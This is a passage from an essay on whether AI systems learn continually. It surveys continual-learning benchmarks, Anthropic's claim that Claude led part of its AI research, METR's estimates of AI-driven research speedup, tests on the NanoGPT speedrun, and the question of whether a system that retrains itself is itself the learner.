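| System A | 80% | 80% |
| System B | 50% | 70% |

System A does better throughout, but only System B has improved. B's improvement may not come from learning, because the last ten tasks might be easier. To find out, we could run B again and erase its notes after every task. If its score still rises from 50% to 65%, only five points of the original improvement came from experience.

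In a test of learning, a stronger model might get a higher score without learning anything from the test. To prevent this, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes in each of its six domains a hidden pattern that a model can't have learned in training. The domains include database queries, signal processing, strategic games and demand forecasting. For instance, a shop's sales might follow a pattern that exists nowhere else, so a model can forecast them well only by learning from its earlier forecasts.

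*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary office work. It tested 17 combinations of eleven versions of leading models and four harnesses. Every system did the same sequence of tasks with its weights frozen, but kept whatever its harness had stored. The designers graded the work against 16,125 criteria that people had written and checked, and concluded that continual learning is a key challenge for current harnesses.

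A smaller experiment, *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), tests whether practice on basic tasks helps agents with advanced ones in a simulated environment. It has 168 basic tasks and 100 advanced ones. An agent attempts an advanced task either without preparation or after completing two related basic tasks. It can use that practice through in-context learning, where the earlier experience is part of its input, or through a separate method called skill learning. *EmbodiedCLBench* treats success on the advanced tasks as a direct measure of continual learning, but a strong model may succeed without any practice, so the improvement over the unprepared attempt is the better measure. Two tasks is also very little practice, since a person learning a trade might do hundreds.

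Research is harder to learn. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small machine-learning project. The agent forms ideas about how to model some data, writes and runs code, and chooses among several solutions within a fixed budget. The experimenters measure how experience from earlier projects affects where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it finishes. Measuring these separately is useful because notes from earlier projects can give an agent a better start but also keep it from trying anything new.

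Evidence for learning within a single session is stronger. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its own reasoning between moves. The increase suggests that the model was learning as it played, since a system that can't learn wouldn't benefit from a better memory of what it had tried.

These experiments show clear progress since 2025, when *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. However, they cover sequences of tasks within particular fields, whereas learning a profession takes years and involves deciding which skills to acquire as well as acquiring them.

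### Models that help to build models

An AI system might also extend what it can eventually do by designing a better successor, as Bostrom's fast mind does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what, so the figure is hard to interpret without an independent check.

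METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that AI caused most of this acceleration, mainly through researchers using models as assistants.

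Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in the speed of progress from 1 to 1.9. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI's share is 0.72, so without its help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

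Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also says that AI is speeding up research but "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

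Other factors could explain at least some of the speedup. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff or experiments. And the index measures well-specified tasks, on which models have been improving fastest.

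METR has also tested models on research directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, through 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, much of it on ideas that failed.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that was already very fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which people and the model achieve equal gains. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above a model's horizon, paying people was cheaper.

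The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, but found many of them unoriginal. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers similarly attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

A speedup from AI may level off. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers achieve a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total approaches 20%. If the improvements didn't shrink, the total would grow without limit, as in Yudkowsky's uranium example. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

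METR's later finding is compatible with theirs, because useful assistants can double a company's pace without starting a self-reinforcing cycle. But METR warned that progress could accelerate further. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Who did the learning?

People who think AI systems can already learn in the way general intelligence requires can point out that humans also learn with separate parts. Someone with severe damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, may be unable to remember new people she meets, even though she can still talk and reason. We still say that healthy people can learn, even though the rest of their brain relies on the hippocampus to do so. On this view, a language model is one part of a larger learner that also includes its notes, its tools and its next round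 of training.

However, retraining a model differs from learning with a hippocampus because it relies on engineers outside the system. When a developer retrains a model to do bookkeeping, people may choose the subject, collect the examples, decide which answers are right and check whether the training worked. The model then resembles the blank laptop, which gains whatever program someone installs. If the model depends on all this help, its success doesn't show that it could have learned bookkeeping itself.

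Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on how much of the learning the system does itself. If the accountancy firm's model detected that its treatment of deposits was wrong, wrote its own note and used it the next day, the model and its file together learned the rule. If the clerk wrote the note, the system did much less of the learning. The same distinction applies in principle to retraining, since an agent could identify a gap in its knowledge of deposits, make its own exercises, train a copy of itself on them and test the result.

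Current agents are better at some parts of training and testing models than others. In OpenAI's figures, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 29% of the time at building the environments in which models train and take tests. METR's staff judged that none of the tests designed by models were useful. Poor test design is a serious weakness in a system that has to teach itself, because without a good test it can't measure whether it has learned anything.

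A direct test of an agent's ability to learn would be to give it a job that its developer hadn't trained it for, along with a library, some computing power, permission to retrain itself and six months. Its human colleagues could answer the questions they would answer for an apprentice, but they couldn't write exercises for it or adjust its training. The agent would then need to be compared with a copy whose weights stayed fixed and which kept no notes, because a capable enough model might have been able to do the job on the first day.
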